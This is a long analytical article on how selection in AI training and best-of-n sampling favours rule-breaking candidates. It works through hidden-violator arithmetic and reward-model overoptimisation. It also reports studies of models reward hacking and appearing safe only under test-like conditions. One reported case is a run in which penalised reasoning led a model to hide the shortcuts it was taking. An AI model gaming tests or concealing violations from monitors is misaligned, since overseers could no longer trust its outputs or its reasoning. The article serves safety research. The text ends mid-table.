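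### Prediction 2: A very strict rule narrows a reproducing population to descendants of the first compliant candidates

In Deb's welded-beam runs, the first feasible designs beat every infeasible one, and most populations ended up with expensive designs. The first agent to pass a hard safety test would have the same advantage, even if it were mediocre at its job. Its descendants would inherit its other traits, including faults that no test covers.

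A population with little variation is also fragile. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models lineages of AI copies that all follow one policy and face the same circumstances. Having more members doesn't protect such a lineage, because if they all take an unrewarded action, none of them is copied. Similarly, every member of a population descended from a single agent might fail the same new safety test.

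Testing this prediction requires a record of each candidate's parents and a second run with the same selection pressure but a softer rule. The second run is needed for comparison because lineages die out under any selection, even random selection. The prediction fails if as many of the original lineages survive under the strict rule as under the softer one.

### Prediction 3: Winners crowd the measured limit

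If breaking a constraint improves the objective, the best candidates that pass will usually be close to the limit. For example, a developer might test models on 500 harmful requests and accept any model that complies with at most 25 of them, or 5%. If less cautious models also score higher on helpfulness, the winners will tend to comply with 25 or slightly fewer. Some winners will have a long-run compliance rate above 5%, since a model with a rate of 6% still passes the test about one time in five.

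These results predict that winners will be closer to the limit than other compliant candidates, and that some winners will exceed it on a new set of requests. The prediction is wrong if caution reduces helpfulness but winners are no closer to the limit than the other compliant candidates. A pass-or-fail test has no measurable distance to a limit, so the sign there would be programs that work on the tested inputs but fail on similar ones.

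Gains from a search can carry over to new tests. Chen and colleagues tested their agents' best methods on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on larger models, and the methods still reduced the faults. These tests measured the objective but did not check whether the methods still met the capability constraint.

### Prediction 4: Undetected violators gain share as selection strengthens

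Suppose 1% of a population are hidden violators, and each leaves 10% more offspring per round than a compliant candidate does. There is one violator for every 99 compliant candidates at the start, and each round multiplies that ratio by 1.1. The two groups are equal after *t* rounds, where

(1/99) × 1.1ᵗ = 1, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

| Round | Share of hidden violators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
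| 10 | 2.6% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

Halfway to the 48th round, violators still make up only 9% of the population. An auditor who could recognise every violator but examined only ten candidates would find none about 39% of the time.

In tournaments of two, a violator has a 10% advantage if it beats compliant candidates just 55% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, the same difference in scores gives an advantage of about 22% in tournaments of five, and violators reach half the population in about 23 rounds.

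Even a weak check can prevent this if its misses are random. Removing a random one in 11 violators each round exactly cancels a 10% advantage. A check that always misses the same kind of violator is much less effective. If it immediately removes 90% of violators but can never detect the other 10%, those start at about 0.1% of the population and reach half of it after 72 rounds instead of 48.

Chance can also eliminate violators that have an advantage, particularly in small populations. The line of a single violator with a 10% advantage in a population of 100 has about an 82% chance of dying out. One run in which violators disappear is therefore weak evidence against the prediction. A better experiment would repeat the search many times at two or more levels of selection pressure and audit the populations with a test that wasn't used in selection. If the share of hidden violators doesn't,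 on average, rise faster under stronger selection, the prediction is wrong.

The ordinary score can't replace that audit. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in test-like situations. In some cases, the models' ordinary scores held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common.

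### Prediction 5: Keeping varied or slightly infeasible candidates helps the search but leaves violators in the pool

A program that is very fast but fails one test may be a single edit away from being fast and correct. Keeping it gives the search a way across the kind of gap where it got stuck under the strict rule in Xu and colleagues' example. But its descendants may inherit the fault, and the evaluator could wrongly pass any that do. If a search reserves three places for infeasible candidates in each of 50 rounds, and a test wrongly passes 10% of them, about 15 of the 150 will be treated as feasible.

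Unlike an infeasible beam design, an infeasible agent might do harm while it remains in the population. In one of the GenProg cases, a program deleted the answer files, which gave every other program a perfect score.

With the same number of evaluations, a search that keeps some candidates that violate constraints should find better feasible solutions than one that discards them. An independent audit should also find more violators in its population. Either prediction could fail without the other. Whether more violators are selected at the end depends on the final check, which can be much stricter than the rule for choosing parents.

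### Where the analogy may fail

Best-of-*n* selection involves no reproduction, so nothing can compound over 48 rounds and no lineage can take over. Predictions 2 and 5 don't apply unless developers train the model on the winning answers or use them as starting points for new ones. Prediction 4 still applies in a weaker form, because a larger *n* means stronger selection within the single round.

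In population-based training, the networks keep learning between selections, so several might pick up the same violation independently, or a descendant might unlearn one it inherited. Ancestry would then explain less than it does in Avida, where a program changes only by mutation. Variety may also be easier to restore. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that models specialised for various tasks are common close to a pretrained model's weights, so random guessing and checking can find them. A population of near-identical networks might therefore recover from a collapse like the one that left Deb's welded beams stuck, which would weaken prediction 2.

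When a language model proposes the changes, they are not random. It might propose a known way of cheating in the first round, or it might avoid cheating altogether. This makes prediction 4 harder to test. If 1% of the proposals in each round turn a compliant candidate into a violator, and none turn one back, violators make up 38% of the population after 48 rounds even with no reproductive advantage. A growing share of violators therefore doesn't prove that selection favours them. Developers would need a comparison run that picks parents at random.

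### Gradient training as a form of selection

Most AI training makes many small changes to one network's weights, each in a direction that should improve the score, rather than selecting among separate candidates. This is closer to selection than it looks, at least in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. From the biological side, *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) analyses selection as a process by which a population learns about its environment.

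Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat all of a model's possible answers as the population. If *s* is how strongly an answer shows some trait, and *w* is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before, then

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *s*) + E[*w* × Δ*s*]

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The first term is positive if training favours answers that have the trait, whatever the reason. The second term covers changes in the answers' trait scores, and is zero for traits that can be read from the text. In the 48-round example, *s* is 1 for a violator and 0 otherwise. The first term adds 0.1 percentage points in the first round, and 2.4 points in a round that starts with violators making up half the population.

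Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the trained models. When they were right at least half the time, five of the nine runs ended with models that followed nearly every wrong suggestion. The training did not reward agreement itself, but answers that agreed with the suggestion were often correct.

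The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes, but the equation is true by definition, so the match mainly shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate its terms. The researchers describe the equation as a way to account for changes that have already happened, not to forecast a training run.

Gradient training can also reduce variety. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments where a judge's hidden traits reached other models through the scores it gave them. As training went on, there were more and more groups of eight answers in which every answer received the same reward, so the models had nothing to learn from those groups. The models kept the traits they had already picked up. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, which makes a model's starting point important.

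### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case that resembles Ofria's speed test. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, while words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

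If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. The ratio of unmentioned to mentioned shortcuts rose 4.5-fold, about as much as it would over 16 rounds of selection if unmentioned shortcuts had a 10% advantage in each round.

The penalty could apply only to shortcuts that the model wrote about. The model would have escaped it by avoiding shortcuts, but it also escaped it by taking them without mentioning them. Similarly, Avida's organisms could pass the speed test either by being slow or by stopping during it. Neither the model nor the organisms needed to intend to hide anything. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

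In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a penalty meant to keep models from drifting too far from their original behaviour had a similar effect. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described genuine attempts to solve the problem. This may be because ordinary-looking reasoning kept most of the text close to what the original model would have written.

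### Which traits spread during training

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that.

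The simpler model in the post *Physics of RL* shows how this could happen. Reward-seeking may carry over between environments and so be reinforced in all of them, while a skill that works in only one environment is reinforced only there. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to become dominant. The post describes several of its own assumptions as unrealistic, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.

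Rarity slows gradient training more than it slows selection among candidates. In the 48-round example, violators multiply at the same rate however few there are. A gradient step, however, learns only from behaviour the model shows. In the simplest case, where a single adjustable number sets how often a trait appears, the trait grows at a slower rate the rarer it is. If it starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, selection takes 24 more rounds, while gradient training takes about nine times as long.

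One of the fixes from digital evolution was to present food and poison in random order. More variety removes shortcuts that depend on one pattern, but if van der Weij and colleagues are right about varied training, it also favours shortcuts that work wherever there is a grader.

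## Best-of-n selection with an imperfect score

Best-of-*n* selection gives the user the highest-scoring of *n* answers to the same request. The scorer is usually a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. As *n* grows, the winner is more likely to be an answer that the reward model overrates. Developers sometimes also train a model on the winners. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 2's developers did this. Such training can carry the reward model's mistakes over into the next model.

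### How strongly best-of-n selects

Suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of *n* scores is below *x* only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(*x*)ⁿ. The expected highest score is therefore

E[max] = ∫ *x* · *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. The integral has no simple formula for general *n*, but it is never more than √(2 ln *n*).

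A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, describes how far selection moves the answers away from what the base model would normally write. It is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of an answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before. To calculate it, rank all possible answers by score and let *u* be an answer's percentile, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Before selection every value of *u* is equally likely. The winner's percentile is below *u* with probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. Among winners ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so the divergence is

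ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × (−1/*n*) = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

| *n* | Expected highest score | Divergence, at most | Chance of outscoring a fresh answer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from 64 answers to 1,000 takes about 16 times as much compute and raises the expected score by only 0.9 standard deviations.

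Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, best-of-*n* almost always picks the better one as *n* grows, and the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The formula gives 3.17 for *n* = 64 and keeps growing with *n*.

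### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the standard early measurement of what happens to true quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences. They then selected answers with the small models and scored the selected answers with the large one.

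True quality first rose with *n* and then fell, while the small models' own scores kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, the curve that fitted best was

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *R* is the improvement over the base model and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and the whole improvement is gone at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if a curve peaked at *n* = 32, answers would be no better than the base model's at about *n* = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still held.

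Gao and colleagues think the fall in true quality comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for instance, which may be true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones. Random error in the scores doesn't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of any gain in score is real on average. That share is half when noise and quality vary equally, so the score would overstate the quality of the best of 64 answers, but that answer would still tend to be better than the best of four.

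Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the effect of the amount of training data. They prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed quality, that the gain can't exceed

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *σ* is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* the divergence, *M* the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and *p* the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. The second limit is the expected-maximum argument again. *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers, about 2*pM* of them relevant, and no method can do better than to pick the best of those.

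They then repeated the older experiment at a larger scale, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people. They used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers to each of 128 test requests. The best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*. For the smallest reward model, this explained 99.2% of the variation, barely more than the 99.0% explained by ln *M*, but both fitted far better than growth in proportion to *M* or its square root. Since the divergence grows like ln *n*, the bound suggests increasing *n* at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

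### When a fall is unavoidable

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that this shape is a mathematical consequence of selecting by score. Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of answers at percentile *u*. The average quality of the winner is then

*V*(*n*) = ∫ *Q*(*u*) *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*, with *u* from 0 to 1

Raising *n* always makes the selected answer more likely to come from the highest percentiles of the score. At first, this makes good answers more likely to be selected than poor ones. But if the very highest scores belong to bad answers, these eventually start to displace the good ones, and raising *n* further makes a bad selection more likely.

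Suppose that an answer's quality equals its percentile by reward-model score, as a fraction from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% are worthless. The expected quality of the highest-scoring of *n* answers is then *V*(*n*) = 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ × *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.45 for *n* = 1, 0.62 for *n* = 4, 0.39 for *n* = 16 and 0.04 for *n* = 64. So at *n* = 64, selecting with a reward model that is right about 95% of answers is worse than picking an answer at random.

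The theorem allows four patterns as selection gets stronger: quality can improve throughout, decline throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It covers any method in which strengthening selection always shifts weight from lower scores to higher ones, so switching to another such method can't prevent the fall. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. If the correct answers were those with scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%, accuracy would rise, fall and rise again, from 40% for one answer to 61% for the best of three, 10% for the best of 100 and almost 100% for the best of 10,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more careful version in *Whether or Where?*, showing that *V* can't have more turning points than *Q*, so if *Q* has one peak, *V* has at most one.

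### Soft best-of-n and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-*n* chooses among the *n* answers at random, with each answer's probability proportional to e raised to the power of *λ* times its score. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3, a *λ* of 1 gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, while a *λ* of 3 gives the top answer 95%. A *λ* of 0 makes all three equally likely, and a very large *λ* amounts to ordinary best-of-*n*. Stochastic ranking also departs from the strict order at random, but unlike soft best-of-*n*, it does so with a probability that doesn't depend on how far apart two candidates are.

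In the example where the top 5% is worthless, soft selection from a very large pool reaches a quality of about 0.59 at the best *λ* (about 4.5, if the score is the percentile). This is slightly lower than the quality from best-of-four, but ordinary best-of-*n* on the same pool would give almost zero.

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting. It needs a sample of answers with both the ordinary score and a measure of true quality, perhaps from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the point where stronger selection stops helping. For ordinary best-of-*n*, that is the *n* at which the slope of *V* is zero:

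∫ *Q*(*u*)(1 + *n* ln *u*)*u*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u* = 0

In the example above, the solution is just under 4. For soft best-of-*n*, the condition is that quality and percentile have zero covariance among the selected answers. Raising *λ* helps as long as higher-scoring answers in that group are still better on average. The method assumes a single peak, so standard numerical methods can find the *λ* at which the covariance is zero.

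In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single request and made the score misleading for only the top 5%. From about *n* = 50, soft best-of-*n* with a tuned *λ* gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n*. They also tested small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where quality rose and then fell, a well-chosen *λ* kept it at the peak. Where the reward model was misleading from the start, the best *λ* was zero, which means ignoring the scores.

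### One rule-breaker in a thousand

Best-of-*n* has no constraint of its own, so developers often add a checker that discards answers that break a rule. Suppose 10% of answers break the rule, and the checker catches 90% of those and passes every answer that follows it. About 1.1% of the passing answers then break the rule.

If the user gets a random passing answer, the risk is 1.1%, however many answers the model writes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies this situation, with a model that rewrites a program until it passes some tests. Because some wrong programs pass, accuracy has a limit that more resampling can't raise. If 20% of a model's programs are correct and the tests pass 10% of the wrong ones, at most 71% of the accepted programs are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below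 10 once they accounted for the harm of accepting wrong programs.

Ranking the passing answers by score makes the selected answer more likely to break the rule if breaking it raises the score. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and violating answers average one standard deviation higher. At *x* standard deviations above the compliant mean, the density of violating answers is e^(*x* − ½) times that of compliant answers. This ratio is about 15 at a score of 3.2, which is close to the usual top score among 1,000 answers.

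| Passing answers | Chance that the winner breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 26% |

With 1,000 answers, a violator is therefore selected one time in six, even though the checker is right 99% of the time overall. Violators make up 10% of the answers, and the checker misses 10% of them. Adding a second checker that also caught 90% of violators, and whose mistakes were independent of the first one's, would reduce the rate to about 2%.

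### How much depends on the tails

These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve, whose tails thin out very fast. An advantage of one standard deviation then matters more and more at higher scores. With other distributions the outcome can be quite different, even if the standard deviation and the violators' average advantage stay the same:

| Distribution of scores | Best of 1,000 | As *n* grows without limit |
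|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16% | 100% |
| Laplace, with exponential tails | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, with heavy tails | 2% | 1.1% |

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than under any exponential curve. With heavy tails, an advantage of one standard deviation matters little among the highest scores, because the winner is an answer whose score was extremely lucky.

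Heavy tails keep violators out of first place in the table only because selection has nearly stopped working, so true quality stops mattering too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an independent error, and accepts only answers that score above some threshold. If the error has sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of unselected answers. If the error's tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing as the threshold rises.

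The extreme scores might also come from the violation itself. If one violating answer in 100 gets an enormous score because of a flaw in the scoring, the best of 1,000 passing answers is one of these 10% of the time, and the best of 10,000 is 67% of the time. Violating answers can also be selected without having a higher average score. If their scores are normally distributed with the same mean as the others but a 50% larger standard deviation, one of them is selected 17% of the time at *n* = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that when errors are normal and their size depends on quality, selection settles, as *n* grows, on the level of quality with the noisiest scores, even if that level is below average.

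Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of real reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama model were close to normally distributed, and a deliberate search for high-scoring nonsense found only small gains. Scores for random text were harder to classify. The researchers suspect that real errors aren't independent of quality, so their reassuring result for light tails may not apply even to a reward model that has them.

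### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If reward models go wrong mainly on unusual answers, a program could subtract points for being unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, published this method in April. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using only typical answers from the base model. On typical answers the prediction is good, and on unusual ones it tends to be poor. The adjusted score is

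adjusted score = score − *λ* × prediction error

This has the form of Deb's penalty formula, but the penalty is for being unfamiliar and not for breaking a rule.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, up to 512 answers per question, and three sets of questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 harder ones, and BigBench-Hard a range of reasoning tasks. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best *n* and then at *n* = 512:

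| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the fall on GSM8K and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, however, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar answer. The reward model was of little use there, so these results reflect its weakness more than how well the combination works.

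Part of the gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning, because familiar answers tend to follow the required format. On a question about laundry, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. On another question, the top answer with the penalty was short, correct and in the right format, but the reward model alone had ranked it 976th.

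The penalty weight mattered less than in Deb's runs on the welded beam. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at *n* = 512 rose from 71.2% without the penalty to 76.0% at a weight of 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. Yu and colleagues had first put the scores and the prediction errors on the same scale, which presumably made the results less sensitive to the weight.

### How common the fall is

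Gui and colleagues, writing in October, wanted to know which reward models have this problem. The usual tests measure how often a reward model ranks a random pair of answers correctly, but best-of-*n* depends on the model's accuracy at the top of its score range. With *n* = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time.

Their measure is the average true quality of the top-scoring answers minus that of all answers. If it is negative, the answers the reward model scores highest are worse on average than random picks. They calculated it for 13 reward models on five sets of questions with checkable answers, comparing the four top-scoring answers to each question with all 32.

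It was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Performance there with one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, peaked at *n* = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by *n* = 32. Three other reward models reduced performance from *n* = 2, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points by *n* = 32.

Gui and colleagues then used half the data to choose a cap on *n* for each combination with a negative tail, and tested the cap on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points. Soft best-of-*n* raised it by as much. The ordinary measure of ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the new measure did, so a developer who already has the ordinary measure may learn little from the new one.

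This is good evidence that the fall is less common at moderate *n* than one might expect from the 2022 curves, but it doesn't show that a larger *n* would be safe. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% of answers rarely shows up with 32 answers per question, and starts to matter only when *n* approaches 1,000.

### Robots that weigh safety against progress

In most of these experiments, quality is a single number. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, a study from November, measured safety and task completion separately. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements controlled a simulated robot arm in 60 tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching an obstacle or a person's hand. Every five steps it proposed between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted what each would do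 and gave it a safety score from −1 to 0 and a progress score from −1 to 1. The robot carried out the proposal with the highest value of

0.5 × safety + 0.5 × progress

The researchers then introduced errors into the predictions but left the simulated world unchanged. They added noise of about 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects, or made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. They ran each task ten times in each condition.

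With accurate predictions, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of runs that finished safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With faulty predictions, averaged over the three errors, safe completion rose to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. More search still helped on average, but prediction errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and four-fifths of the reduction in violations.

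Performance did get worse on some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving safety around people, with an arm predicted to respond too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 proposals to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked this group after seeing the results, but the pattern held when they increased the runs per task to 18.

#### Weighted scores and safety-first selection

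The weighted sum is a penalty method, so a high progress score can outweigh a safety violation, as with the 9.9 cm beam. A proposal with a safety score of −0.2 and a progress score of 0.8 gets 0.3, and beats a safe proposal with a progress score of 0.5, which gets 0.25. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice, meaning that the robot goes ahead even though the simulator predicts the violation, which can happen even when the predictions are perfect.

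They compared the weighted sum with a safety-first rule, which discards every proposal with a predicted violation and picks the one with the most progress from the rest. This is feasibility-first ranking, except that the rule picks nothing if every proposal looks unsafe, whereas Deb's rules pick the one with the smallest violation.

Safety-first selection rules out accepted unsafe choices by definition, but it doesn't prevent missed ones, where the simulator wrongly predicts no violation. Under noisy positions, the number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75. Some of that rise may come from difficult decisions that the five-proposal count leaves out. With five proposals, the rule found nothing that looked safe in 268 decisions, while with 75 it always found something. For the two other prediction errors, the researchers counted missed choices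 under the weighted sum, with nearly the same number of decisions for each *n*, so those counts don't have this problem. Missed choices rose from 17 to 50 when the predicted arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

Changing the ranking rule can't prevent these mistakes. If the weighted sum picks a proposal that looks safe, that proposal has the most progress of all those that look safe, so safety-first selection would pick it too. As with the carrier-landing simulator, the evaluator detects no violation, so the ranking rule has nothing to penalize.

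#### Softer selection and new weights

Khattar and colleagues also tried soft best-of-*n* with 75 proposals, at four settings. The table gives the settings that they highlight for each type of error:

| Prediction error | Selection | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Highest score | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions | Highest score | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Noisy positions | Soft | 45.8% | 8.2% |
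| Arm too weak | Highest score | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too weak | Soft | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | Highest score | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Arm too strong | Soft | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Under the two arm errors, soft selection finished more tasks safely than strict selection did with perfect predictions, but under noisy positions it did not. With 600 runs per row, a three-point difference could easily be chance, and picking from four settings slightly inflates the soft-selection results. The difference could also be real, because even a perfect simulator predicted only five steps ahead. Its score was therefore a proxy for finishing the task, and following that proxy strictly may itself have hurt performance.

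Finally, they fitted new weights for safety and progress to each type of error, using a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026). On the hardest tasks around people, with soft selection in both cases, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across all the held-out tasks, the too-strong arm gained much less, going from 52.3% to 53.9%, and safe completion in the too-weak arm fell from 54.2% to 48.8%.

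When positions were noisy, the fitted weight for safety was exactly zero. The fitting procedure maximised the average of true safety and true progress, and the noisy safety prediction was apparently too unreliable to improve that average. Safe completion rose by about two points, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. Fitting a penalty weight in this way may therefore remove a constraint because it is poorly measured.

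### What caution costs

The usual reply to these results is that selection can be less greedy. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary best-of-*n* must eventually get worse as *n* grows in their setting, and give a method that doesn't. It limits how much more likely selection can make any answer than it was under the base model, so past a certain point extra answers no longer raise the score. In their experiments on GSM8K, the method's accuracy levelled off, while that of ordinary best-of-*n* declined.

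No method can fully make up for a poor reward model, however. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the shortfall from a good answer is at least

¼ √(*C* × *ε*²)

where *ε* is the reward model's typical error and *C* measures how rarely the base model produces such an answer. If the base model writes it 1% of the time, *C* is 100. With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall can then be 0.125 or more, however many answers the model writes.

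Cautious selection can also discard good answers. Yu and colleagues object that Huang and colleagues' method treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them, and that it seldom beats ordinary best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) show in *Best-of-Tails* that greedy selection is better when scores have light tails, because a very high score then usually means a very good answer, and that caution is better when tails are heavy. Their method estimates how heavy the tails are and adjusts its caution to match.

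The simplest precaution is to use a smaller *n*, though this also reduces the expected gain in score. In the example with the 90% checker, cutting the pool from 1,000 answers to 100 keeps 77% of the gain and reduces the chance that a violator wins from 16% to 8.6%. Cutting it to 10 reduces that chance to 3.7% but keeps less than half of the gain. The same trade-off applies when a developer trains a model from many random seeds and keeps the best one.

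More refined methods can do better than this, but HedgeTune and the cap from Gui and colleagues both require a sample of answers whose true quality is known, which a developer may not have. The familiarity penalty doesn't require one, but it works only on rule-breaking answers that look unusual. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of its answers, those answers are fairly typical for that model, and a predictor trained on the model's answers may not score them as unusual.

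## Population-based training of neural networks

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, but developers have to choose other settings, called hyperparameters. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A bad choice can ruin a long run, and the best value often changes during training. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed training many networks at once and using selection among them to adjust the settings. The search takes about as long as training one network. In long runs, however, the best network in such a population can end up worse than the best of an equal number of networks trained separately.

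### One round with ten networks

The program repeats four operations for each network:

1. Train the network for a while with its current settings.
2. Evaluate it, for instance by its accuracy on data held back from training.
3. If its score is in the bottom 20% of the population, replace its weights and settings with those of a random network from the top 20%. Jaderberg and colleagues call this step "exploit".
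4. After such a replacement, multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random. They call this step "explore".

With ten networks, each round replaces two. In this invented example, the learning rate is the only setting:

| Network | Accuracy | Learning rate | After the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 0.010 | Unchanged |
| B | 70% | 0.020 | Unchanged |
| C to H | 60–69% | Various | Unchanged |
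| I | 55% | 0.100 | B's weights, learning rate 0.020 × 0.8 = 0.016 |
| J | 48% | 0.001 | A's weights, learning rate 0.010 × 1.2 = 0.012 |

Everything networks I and J had learned is lost, and eight of the ten family lines remain. If the ranking never changed, A's line would hold the top two places in the next round, then grow by two networks per round and fill the population in the fifth round. In practice, rankings change because every network keeps training. Jaderberg and colleagues allowed 2,000 training steps between rounds for networks that translated text, and 1 to 10 million steps of play for networks that learned games.

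Selection can use a score that training can't optimise directly. For translation from English to German, Jaderberg and colleagues selected by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. Their method raised BLEU by 0.52 points on the sentences used for selection and by 0.35 on a separate test set, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over. For image generators, they selected by a quick version of the standard quality score but reported the standard version, to avoid overfitting to the reported number. The quick score rose by 0.41 and the standard score by 0.44, so the whole gain carried over.

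### Small populations and surviving lineages

Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training with random search, in which the same number of networks start with random settings and never copy each other. The table shows how much the best network's score changed on four Atari games, averaged over three repeats:

| Game | 10 networks | 20 networks | 40 networks | 80 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
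| Amidar | −13% | +49% | +41% | +47% |
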